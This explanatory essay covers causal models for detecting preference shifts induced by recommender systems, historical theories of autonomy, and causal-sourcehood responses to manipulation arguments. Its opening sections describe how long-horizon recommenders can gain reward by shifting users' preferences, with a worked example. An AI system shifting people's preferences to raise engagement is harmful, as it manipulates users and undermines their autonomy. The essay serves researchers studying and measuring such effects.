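# Causal models of preference formation for detecting AI-induced preference shifts

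## Induced preference shifts and the causal tools used to study them

Causal models of preference formation describe mathematically how a person comes to like and dislike things, and how those preferences would have developed under other circumstances. AI safety researchers build them mainly to study recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on social media, video and shopping sites. They worry that this selection can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

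A preference shift is a change over time in what a person favours, whatever the cause. An induced preference shift is the part of that change that researchers attribute to an AI system. They measure it against a baseline trajectory, the course the person's preferences would have taken under a chosen alternative, such as no system or one that shows items at random. Philosophers have a longer-standing interest in how preferences form. On a historical theory of autonomy, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it came about, and a causal model is one way to formalise part of that history.

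### What a recommender maximises

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a recommender as a system that narrows a large pool of items down to the ones a user will see. The YouTube homepage and the Facebook News Feed are familiar examples. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) divides the process into four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, uses little computation to make a first selection from what may be billions of candidates, scores each remaining item for the user, and then reorders the list for secondary reasons such as avoiding repetition.

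Formal work compresses all this into a few terms. The list that the user sees is a slate. The rule that turns the user's history into the next slate is a policy. A reward is a number that scores each step, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A Markov decision process puts these together: at each step there is a state (what matters about the user and the situation), an action (the slate), a reward, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over many steps, by trial and error on live users, in a simulator or from logged records. The quantity it maximises is usually the expected value of

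r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A myopic policy maximises r₀ alone. Suppose a user, Ruth, clicks on 30% of the football posts she sees and 20% of the political ones. A myopic recommender shows her football. Suppose also that a month of mostly political posts would raise her click rate on politics to 50%, while a month of football would leave her rate on football unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of two months, football yields 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 discounted clicks per post and politics yields 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. The long-horizon policy therefore shows her politics, and it does so only because this raises her click rate, even though the sum has no term for the change in her preferences.

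In this literature, a system has an "incentive" to shift a user's preferences if the policy with the highest score is one that shifts them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons to expect such incentives in practice. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones. They add that myopic systems can also shift users' preferences in undesirable directions. A myopic policy gains nothing by planning such a shift, but Ruth's interests can still drift in response to what it shows her.

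It is a little hard to say how far real platforms have moved towards long horizons. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders by reinforcement learning, lists the cost and risk of converting industrial systems among the obstacles. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), from Pinterest, gives as its ideal a discounted sum like the one above, with a reward of 1 whenever the user comes back within a set time. It does not optimise this sum directly, because returns are sparse, delayed and difficult to credit to any one recommendation. Pinterest's system instead rewards a recommendation for what the user does later in the same session, such as saving further posts, and it has been deployed across the home feed, search and notifications. Such a system falls between the two poles, because it need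 not plan a sequence of slates but is rewarded for how the user behaves afterwards.

### What the models call a preference

In most of these models, a preference is a hidden variable that the researcher infers from choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a matching list of features, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. In their choice model, if all items are equally common in the slate, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e raised to the power β × value, where β sets how reliably the user picks what she values most.

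If β is 1 and two posts have values 2 and 1, the user picks the better one about 73% of the time. She would do the same if her preferences were twice as strong and β were half as large. Choices alone therefore do not determine how strong a preference is, and the researcher has to make a further assumption. Carroll and colleagues concede this and argue that some assumption about choice is close to unavoidable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a more general formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot reveal both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality without normative assumptions.

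A hidden variable inferred from clicks can also reflect things that are not preferences in the ordinary sense. Ruth may click on more political posts because her beliefs have changed: she has learned that an election is three weeks away. Franklin and colleagues distinguish beliefs, which are cognitive states about what the world is like, from preferences, which are conative states about what it ought to be like. Her clicks may also reflect a mood, if she is anxious this week and scrolling for reassurance. Or she may click on political quarrels every evening and wish that she didn't, in which case her clicks conflict with her considered values.

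There is some evidence for that last gap. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to curate a feed for an invented person, the participants built one that they found higher in quality and more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have it, but it does show that a click-based variable would miss some people's preference for higher-quality news.

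Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preference" is a hidden variable behind momentary behaviour and is poorly suited to long-term preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the term "unconscionably vague" but still use it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. The vagueness matters most when someone infers from a change in the hidden variable that the person now wants something else, and it seems wise to treat that inference as a separate claim each time.

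### Graphs, equations and interventions

Suppose someone could measure Ruth's interest in politics directly, on a scale from 0 to 10. It starts the month at 2. During the month, her feed shows her some political posts, her friends talk about politics, and she thinks about it on her own. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so arrows run into Interest from Earlier interest, Feed, Friends and Reflection. An arrow also runs from Earlier interest to Feed, because the recommender uses her past clicks. Interest and the feed therefore affect each other, and the graph avoids a loop by giving each month's interest its own variable.

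A structural causal model replaces the arrows with equations, each stating how a variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors outside the model. With invented numbers, and straight lines to keep the arithmetic easy:

- Feed = 3 + 0.5 × Earlier interest
- Interest = Earlier interest + 0.5 × Feed + Friends + Reflection + Other
- Clicks = Feed × Interest ÷ 10

Feed is the number of political posts in every ten, and Clicks is how many of those the user clicks. Friends and Reflection are how many points each adds to the user's interest, and Other represents everything not included in the model.

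The equations show why simply comparing users is misleading. Suppose a second user is like Ruth except that her initial interest is 4 instead of 2. She gets five political posts in ten where Ruth gets four, and she ends the month 2.5 points more interested than Ruth. Someone looking only at the feeds and the final interests would attribute all 2.5 points to the one extra post. By the equation, the post contributed 0.5 points and her higher initial interest contributed the other 2.

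An intervention, written do(Feed = 0), replaces the equation for Feed with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. A randomised trial does the same thing physically. If a coin flip decides how political each user's feed is, earlier interest no longer affects it, and the average difference between the groups is the effect of the feed.

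A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a particular person, given what did happen. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) computes it in three steps. Suppose four in ten posts in Ruth's feed were political, her friends and her reflection contributed one point each, and she ended the month at 7.

1. Use the evidence to work out the background factors. The known causes give 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Other must be 1 for Ruth.
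2. Make the change, here do(Feed = 0).
3. Solve the equations again with Ruth's own background factors. The result is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.

Without political posts, then, Ruth would have ended at 5. No experiment can check that figure, because nobody can run Ruth's month twice, so it depends on the equations being right. Pearl makes the same point about medical trials, which can measure the average effect of a treatment but cannot show what fraction of the patients who recovered would have stayed ill without it.

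Counterfactuals can also be nested. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) discuss a very similar case, in which posts affect a user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect clicks. They ask how often the user would click on the actual posts if she held the opinion that different posts would have given her. Ruth actually clicks 4 × 7 ÷ 10 = 2.8 times in every ten posts. If her feed stayed the same but her interest were 5, as it would have been without political posts, she would click 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2 times. The difference of 0.8 clicks is due to the change in her interest.

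### Three questions about one change

Ruth's case separates three questions that people often conflate when they argue about feeds and political interest: whether her preferences changed, whether the system caused the change, and whether the change was objectionable.

Even telling whether her preferences changed is hard, because only her clicks are visible, not her interest. If the recommender doubles the political posts in her feed, her political clicks double even if her interest stays the same. Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to predict which barely active Pinterest users would become regulars. Frequent clicking seemed to make this more likely, but the relationship reversed once they corrected for how many posts each user had seen. Ashton and Franklin describe the general difficulty of telling, from the record of a system that keeps learning, whether the system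 has learned more about the user, the user has changed, or the system has trained the user into behaviour that scores well.

If Ruth did change by five points, we must specify an alternative feed before we can use the equations to calculate how many of those points the recommender caused.

| Alternative feed | Political posts in ten | Ruth's interest would have been | Induced preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
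| No political posts | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Items chosen at random | 2 | 6 | +1 |
| Everything her friends post, newest first | 6 | 8 | −1 |

All three rows describe Ruth under the same model, and in the last row the recommender made her less political than she would otherwise have been. A causal model defines the system's effect only relative to an alternative. Choosing that alternative is a separate problem, because the equations don't determine it.

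Comparison with an alternative can also miss a cause altogether. For example, a friend might be ready to send Ruth the same articles but hold back because the feed already carries them. Without the feed, the friend would send them and Ruth would still end at 7. A measure that only compares two trajectories, like the one in Carroll and colleagues, would therefore find an induced preference shift of zero, even though the feed caused the change. Philosophers call this preemption. One repair discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to hold the friend's silence fixed while varying the feed, which reveals the feed's contribution. No definition of this sort yet matches intuition in every case.

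Improving the equations would not settle whether the change was objectionable. The same two points of induced interest could come from careful reporting that Ruth is glad to have read or from a stream of outrage that she would have refused if asked. Franklin and colleagues accordingly distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Ashton and Franklin write that, for sorting welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, "causal analysis alone won't cut it".

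Theories of autonomy differ over what else we need to know. On a hierarchical theory, it is enough that Ruth considers her new interest and endorses it. On a historical theory, it also matters how she acquired the interest, which a causal model can represent. Suppose the reflection that added one point to her interest was itself a response to what she read, so that an arrow runs from Feed to Reflection and she would not have reflected without the political posts. Compared with a feed that has no political posts, the induced preference shift is now three points instead of two, with two coming directly from the feed and one through her own reflection. A historical theorist may well want to treat that one point differently from the other two.

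## What historical theories of autonomy ask about a preference's past

Historical theories of autonomy developed largely in response to hierarchical theories, on which a preference is autonomous if the person endorses it now. The philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele each worked out a detailed historical theory.

### Endorsing a preference

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will, and a second-order volition is her desire that a particular desire be her will. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but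 has no wish to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. He wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, which is why he can meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. None of the three has free will in Frankfurt's sense, but the willing addict still takes the drug freely, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. If Ruth clicks on political quarrels every evening and wishes she didn't, she is in a milder version of the unwilling addict's position.

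Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility. Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar account of autonomy, which *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) quotes. He describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. On both accounts, we need to know only the person's attitudes at the time, so a causal model of Ruth's month could drop everything before the last day.

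But someone else may have produced the endorsement. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction another person deliberately caused, and he accepts that both may be fully responsible for the addict's drug-taking. A similar conclusion is harder to accept in a case from Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes Mele's later retelling of it. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase competing values. Beth, who knows nothing of this, is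 surprised by her new zest for work and supposes that her old life had gone stale. After careful reflection, she wholeheartedly embraces the new one.

Ann and Beth now have the same relevant attitudes at every level, so a hierarchical theory has to treat them alike. Mele concludes that the brainwashers violated Beth's autonomy and that what distinguishes her from Ann must lie in the past. (Philosophers also use such cases to argue about whether determinism rules out free will.)

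Asking Beth to reflect harder would not help. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) points out that the brainwashers need not damage her ability to reflect. They can make the new values so central that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom examines the values themselves. Requiring her desires to be coherent would not help either. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) objects to theories with this requirement because a manipulator can give someone a coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life.

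### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

A preference can have a troubling history even if nobody manipulated the person who holds it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's preferences change without her noticing because she believes some options are closed to her. The fox would presumably say he is content not to want the grapes, but this is poor evidence that the new taste is his own, because his contentment has the same cause as his change of taste. Similarly, if Ruth's feed never carries news from her home town, she may come to feel that she never cared about it.

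Circumstances can shape higher-order preferences too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to value obedience to her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient desires. Dworkin's account locates her autonomy in the second attitude. Friedman suggests that she might be more autonomous if she acted on the first.

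Elster contrasts adaptive preference formation with character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. A fox who saw that the grapes were out of reach and taught himself to like blackberries would be planning his character. He and the fox in the fable both believe they can't reach the grapes, and both may end up not wanting them, so the difference must lie in how their preferences changed.

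That difference is hard to define. Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever is left after we remove the desires shaped by a short list of irrational mechanisms. Colburn objects that this doesn't explain why those mechanisms belong on the list. The reason can't be that they are unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without planning, and few people would say that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. It also can't be that higher-order preferences play no part in them, because the woman in Friedman's example might unconsciously suppress her dislike of the dishes out of a desire to be obedient.

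Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The first fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour if he recognised that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. On this view, an influence can be covert even if nobody has hidden it.

### Christman's tests

Christman accepts that no one is self-made and that many influences explain everyone's values. He therefore needs a test that Beth fails and that people with ordinary upbringings can pass. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simplified form, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

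1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. the reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The first condition judges the process that produced a desire rather than the desire itself. It is fairly easy to meet, since it requires only that the person not resist that process. People seldom watch their own preferences form, so we will often have to rely on the hypothetical half of the condition. Ruth probably did not notice her interest in politics growing, so we would have to ask whether she would have resisted if she had seen her feed turning political and her interest rising with it. No experiment can check the answer, as with any counterfactual about one person.

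The second condition covers people who fail to resist for the wrong reason, such as someone who attends to her own conditioning under hypnosis and doesn't object. She passes the first condition but fails the second. The second condition also matters for Beth, because whether she meets the first may depend on when we imagine her attending to the brainwashing. She would surely have resisted at the start, but she might have welcomed the rest near the end, when she already had most of Ann's values.

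Christman's third condition, minimal rationality, is deliberately weak. It requires that a person's beliefs not be manifestly inconsistent and that her preferences be transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). He does not require a complete ranking of everything she might want, because most people have none. He also does not require her to have objectively good reasons for her desires, because this would separate autonomy from the judgments that real people make. For similar reasons, he does not list processes that destroy autonomy. He argues that for any process someone might put on the list, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way.

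Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes two problems with the 1991 conditions. First, irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done if she had reflected. Second, her attitude to a trait may differ from her attitude to how she acquired it. For example, she might love being able to play the piano but hate her teacher's methods. If she would have resisted the lessons, her love of playing could fail to meet the conditions.

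His book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) revises the account. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new conditions, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments. Two of them concern competence:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on the value.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.

The other three concern authenticity:

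3. We imagine her reflecting critically on the value, at length and under a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
4. After this reflection she would not be alienated from the value, where alienation means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. Factors that distort reflection do not constrain the reflection we imagine.

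The pianist now passes even if she disapproves of her lessons, as long as she can remember them accurately and still accept her playing as part of her life. Imagining the reflection under varied conditions should also make the result depend less on chance. Christman asks for non-alienation instead of endorsement because he thinks wholehearted endorsement is too much to expect of people, who often have mixed feelings about their own values.

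Quante doubts this is an improvement. The test is very weak if only deep alienation counts, but about as demanding as the one it replaces if every reservation counts. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes the related complaint that reflection which never takes place seems too little to make anyone autonomous.

For a modeller, an objection from Weimer matters more. He directs it at a 2007 article by Christman, but it also applies to the book, which uses much the same test of imagined reflection and non-alienation. Weimer argues that a person's present psychology determines how she would respond to the imagined reflection, so the theory will have difficulty with pairs like Ann and Beth. One can reply that Beth would be reflecting on a different history from Ann's and might be horrified by it. But she would judge the brainwashing by the values the brainwashers gave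 her, and since she now puts philosophy above nearly everything, she might be grateful to them. Christman could say that the implanted values distort her reflection, but he would then need a way to identify distortion that does not rely on Beth's own judgment, and the obvious way is to look at where the values came from. Weimer classes the 2007 version as sensitive to history but not itself historical, and the same seems true of the 2009 theory, since the past matters in it only as something for the person to think about.

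### Bypassing a person's capacities

Mele's account in *Autonomous Agents* puts less weight on what the person thinks of the process and more on whether it went through her own powers of judgment. He holds that a person does not have a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it, in a technical sense that Weimer sets out. It is sufficient for compulsion that:

- she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life;
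- as a result, she is practically unable to shed it;
- she did not arrange the bypassing herself; and
- she neither has nor had other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, leaving aside any that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she did not ask for.

The relevant capacities include those for rationally assessing and revising one's values and for identifying with values after informed reflection. A person is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could shed it, and nothing else will create them. Beth meets all four conditions if, as Mele supposes, she is stuck with her new values.

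McKenna calls this a negative historical theory, because it requires only that a certain kind of past be absent. He contrasts it with the positive theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, a person acts freely only if she has already taken responsibility for the sources of her action. She does this by coming to see herself, on appropriate evidence, as a fair target of praise and blame.

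Mele counts a preference as compelled only if all of his conditions hold. If Ruth's feed raised her interest in politics by repetition alone, it may have bypassed her judgment, but she could presumably lose the interest by staying off the site for a few months, so it would not be compelled. The same is probably true of many of the preference shifts that worry recommender researchers, so a model that used only Mele's conditions might flag few of them. Those preferences could still fail to be autonomous for reasons other than compulsion.

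Mele himself describes another case. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges it best to get rid of her craving, but she can't. Her craving developed autonomously, and Mele used the case in 1993 to show that Christman's original conditions were not enough. He proposed that a person who cannot shed a desire has it autonomously only if she does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Martin Luther meets this condition because, although he could not do otherwise, he had no wish to. Weimer observes that Mele left the condition out of his 1995 account, which therefore fails to classify Alice's craving as non-autonomous.

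Weimer also thinks the condition is too weak. He imagines a second addict who has the willpower to quit if she ever judged it best, but whose addiction stops her from considering the question rationally. He would add a condition on the present to a historical theory, requiring that people remain able to review a preference when new evidence warrants it. This could matter for a user whose feed gives her little occasion to reconsider.

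### Does the past matter at all?

Frankfurt never accepted that cases like Beth's refute him. In passages from 1975 and 2002 that McKenna quotes, he maintains that moral responsibility depends on "what we are, rather than the history of our development". On his view, if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for what they then do. Frankfurt argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or other people's designs.

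In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) defends a similar conclusion using another of Mele's cases, in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if Beth then injures someone out of malice, her ill will is real and blame is a reasonable response to it, wherever it came from.

This is fairly persuasive about blame, but it does not settle the question of autonomy. McKenna, drawing on Nomy Arpaly, notes that we can hold Beth responsible for what she does now and still recognise that the brainwashers robbed her of the character she had made for herself. Christman asks instead whether a person's preferences deserve the weight that moral and political theories give them. We could blame Beth for missing her sister's wedding to finish an article and still doubt that the dean should cite her new preferences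 to justify her workload.

The theory also faces a regress. If a second-order volition makes a desire the person's own, we can ask what makes the volition her own. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and stopping at the second order without an explanation leaves the theory incomplete. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. But this doesn't distinguish Beth from Ann, because their commitments to philosophy are equally decisive.

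Historical theories face their own regress, because the self that would have resisted, or whose capacities the brainwashers bypassed, was also formed by earlier influences. Christman and Mele both avoid an infinite series by not requiring people to have created themselves. Christman requires only that the reflection be minimally rational and free from inhibiting factors, and Mele requires only that certain things did not happen. This works well for Beth, who already held considered values when the dean intervened. It works less well for the citizens of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's fictional community, whose founders condition them from childhood to want only what they can have. A small child has few capacities to bypass and few earlier values that could conflict with the new ones.

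McKenna's "instant agent" case supports the opposite conclusion. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with firm values and false memories of having developed them. The god also creates Suzie Normal as a single cell, who grows up in the ordinary way and at thirty happens to be Suzie Instant's exact duplicate. Each acts on her values, though she could have done otherwise. It seems arbitrary to say that only Suzie Normal acts freely, just because her values took thirty years to form and Suzie Instant's took a moment. But if Suzie Instant's present psychology is enough for freedom, and Beth's is the same in the relevant respects, Beth seems to be free too.

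A positive historical theory implies that Suzie Instant is not free. A negative one can avoid that conclusion, and McKenna acknowledges that an opponent could appeal to a negative condition. Suzie Instant had no capacities to bypass before she had her values, whereas Beth had both capacities and values for the brainwashers to override. Every user of a recommender has a past, so the case matters here mainly because it favours a model that checks for a damaging process over one that requires a particular good process.

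### What a causal model would have to represent

These theories suggest six requirements, though the theorists do not all hold the same ones.

1. The model has to represent how the preference actually formed. Elster, Mele and the Christman of 1991 all need this. In Christman's 2009 theory the history is instead something the person reflects on, and Frankfurt holds that it is irrelevant.

2. It has to represent the manner of formation as well as the end point. Elster's contrast between adaptation and character planning depends on this, as do Christman's first condition and Mele's idea of bypassing. In Ruth's graph, the path from Feed to Interest that runs through Reflection would have to be separate from the direct one.

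3. The process should engage the person's capacities for reflection and self-control, or at least not bypass them. Mele holds the weaker version, and applies it only to values that the person can't shed. Fischer and Ravizza are closer to the stronger version. In either case the model needs some variable for those capacities, and not merely for what the person reads and clicks.

4. The person's attitude to the process counts. This is mainly Christman's requirement: in 1991 she must not resist the process, and in 2009 she must not be alienated from the result when she reflects on it in the light of the process. Mele gives her attitude a smaller role, by making an exception for bypassing that she arranged herself. The model would have to support a counterfactual in which she finds out how her preference formed.

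5. The influence under review must not distort the review. Christman's conditions on inhibiting and distorting factors are meant to ensure this, and Mele's refusal to count implanted attitudes in a value's favour has a similar effect. If the feed has changed the standards by which Ruth would judge it, the modeller has to remove that effect before consulting her judgment.

6. Nobody has to intend the influence. No one tricks Elster's fox, and neither Christman's conditions nor Mele's mention a manipulator. Frankfurt also thinks intention makes no difference, but only because he thinks the same of every other fact about a preference's origin. On the historical theories, a recommender that shifts Ruth's preferences as a by-product of maximising clicks could undermine her autonomy just as the dean undermined Beth's.

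## Causal models of manipulation in the free will debate

Beth had her own values before the brainwashing. In another of Mele's cases, the manipulator acts before the victim exists. Philosophers use this case to debate whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and earlier events make every later event certain. Compatibilists think it is. Two of them, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, answered Mele's case with a causal model meant to identify the source of an action.

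### A life designed in advance

Tierney and Glick quote Deery and Nahmias's version of the case in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (2020). Danny's parents conceive him in the ordinary way in a deterministic universe. Thirty years later he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, deliberates, and decides to keep the money. Manny's life follows the same course, but a goddess called Diana arranged it. She knows the laws of nature and enough about the state of the universe to work out what any zygote she makes will grow up to do. She wants this theft to happen, so she assembles the zygote that will lead to it.

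The manipulation argument then runs:

1. Manny does not act freely and is not morally responsible for the theft, because of how Diana designed him.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Manny from Danny.
3. So Danny is not free or responsible either, and nor is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

Manny reflects on his desires, responds to reasons and acts under no compulsion, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He also meets conditions that rule out bypassing a person's capacities, like the one in Mele's theory of autonomy. De Marco and Cyr (2024) point out in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that he does not act on attitudes acquired through bypassing. He developed his attitudes just as Danny did.

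A compatibilist can take what McKenna calls the hard line and say that Manny is free, or take the soft line and look for a relevant difference between the two men. McKenna prefers the hard line because he expects opponents to revise the case to remove any proposed difference. Deery and Nahmias took the soft line in an article published online in 2016 and in print in 2017.

### The causal source of an action

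Causal models of manipulation start from interventionism, which builds on the idea that we could exploit causal relationships for control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls that idea common sense. On this view, X causes Y if, in at least some state of the model, an intervention that sets X to a new value would reliably change Y. If we set Danny's decision to "return the wallet", the theft does not happen, so his decision is a cause of the theft. The same is true of Manny's decision, but also of Diana's.

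Deery and Nahmias therefore compare the strength of these causal relations, which they call causal invariance. Suppose X and W are both causes of Y. The relation between X and Y is the stronger one if:

1. with the background held fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other relation does for interventions on W; and
2. it goes on predicting Y through a wider range of relevant changes in the background.

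Tierney and Glick call the first property reliability and the second stability. De Marco and Cyr illustrate reliability with a world-class darts player. She will probably hit whatever part of the board she decides to aim at, so her decisions predict her throws over many values, unlike a beginner's. They illustrate stability with an example from the philosopher Marius Usher, in which one person is shot in the heart and another in the leg, with no medical help nearby. Both die, but the link between the leg wound and the death is less stable, because an ambulance round the corner would have saved the person shot in the leg.

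The causal source of an event is the prior causal variable with the strongest causal invariance relation to it. Deery and Nahmias add to the usual compatibilist requirements that the source of a free action must lie in the agent's own psychology, in the features that compatibilists already think sufficient for free will. They leave open whether someone who fails the requirement has no free will or only less of it.

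### Danny and Manny as graphs

The two histories look like this:

- Conception → Danny's decision → Theft
- Diana's decision → Zygote → Manny's decision → Theft

To compare stability, we keep a cause at its actual value, change something in the background and see whether the theft still follows.

| Change in the background | Danny's conception | The man's own decision to steal | Diana's decision that Manny will steal |
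|---|---|---|---|
| The wallet is brown, not black | Theft | Theft | Theft |
| A teacher makes the boy more honest | No theft | Theft | Theft |
| A police officer turns up after he decides | No theft | No theft | Theft |
| His sister texts, after he decides, that she has landed on Mars | No theft | No theft | Theft |

The last row is Deery and Nahmias's own example. The man is so proud of his sister that he forgets the wallet and walks away. When he made his decision, he could not have accounted for a message he did not know was coming. Diana would have foreseen the message and made a different zygote, perhaps one that grows into a man who switches his phone off that afternoon.

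For Danny, only the first two columns matter, and his decision has the stronger relation to the theft, so the source of the theft is in him. If he had been a more honest boy, the same conception would not have led to a theft, whereas a decision to steal still would. Deery and Nahmias attribute this difference to the tendency of deliberate action to reach the same result by different routes. In an example they take from William James, iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at a card placed in the way, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. A zygote has no such tendency towards a theft thirty years later. Determinism implies that the whole earlier state of the universe made the theft certain, but not that any one event in Danny's distant past would have led to it under other conditions.

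In Manny's case there is a third candidate for the source of the theft, Diana's intention, and it is the actual source. Had she wanted him to return the wallet, she would have made a zygote that grew into a man who returned it. Because she wants him to steal it, nothing in the background can prevent the theft. The second premise of the manipulation argument is then false, even though the two men are alike in every respect from conception onwards.

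This depends on which variable represents Diana. The zygote she makes is no more stably related to the theft than Danny's is, since it would also fail to produce a theft if the boy had met that teacher. Only her decision that he will steal, with everything she would have done to carry it out, has the strong relation to the theft. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, holds that a person is responsible for an effect only if she is the earliest source of robust causation over it. He denies that Diana qualifies because, as Tierney and Glick report his objection, she acts thirty years too early to do anything about rain on the day of the theft. Tierney and Glick reply that if it had been going to rain, she would have planned for it.

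The definition also has a small problem. Deery and Nahmias concede that reliability alone does not separate Diana from Manny, yet their definition, read literally, requires the stronger relation to do better on both criteria. They presumably mean that it must do at least as well on one and better on the other.

### When reliability and stability conflict

Tierney and Glick describe a case in which reliability and stability favour different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on Thursday. The boss decides only whether to hire someone and whom. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the murder, because she could have chosen another day or method and the murder would have varied accordingly. But the boss's decision is more stably related to it. Someone who had decided to kill just for practice might stay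 at home because of rain, a cold or a good film on television. A hired assassin would probably go anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another.

The definition doesn't determine which of them is the causal source. If neither is, then neither is responsible for the murder, which is hard to believe. We could count both as sources by requiring a source to rank first in only one of the two respects. But Manny's decision is as reliably related to the theft as Diana's, so he would count as a source too, and the definition would no longer distinguish him from Danny.

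Ranking one property above the other also causes problems. If reliability takes priority, only the assassin is responsible, and if stability does, only the boss is. Tierney and Glick give a worse case for putting stability first, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. Both the distraction and the pothole were necessary for the crash, but the pothole may well have the more stable relation to it, in which case the driver is not responsible. Considering only agents does not help, because a careful lorry driver nearby whose lorry made the crash worse could also have a more stable relation to it than the distracted driver.

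Finally, sourcehood might come in degrees. The boss and the assassin can then share responsibility, but Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as strongly as Danny's is to his, so they are sources to the same degree. Diana is a greater source than Manny, but that does not make him less of a source unless shares of sourcehood must add up to a fixed total. Tierney and Glick reject that rule because several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together. Every repair therefore either implies implausible verdicts about responsibility or requires giving up the reply to the manipulation argument.

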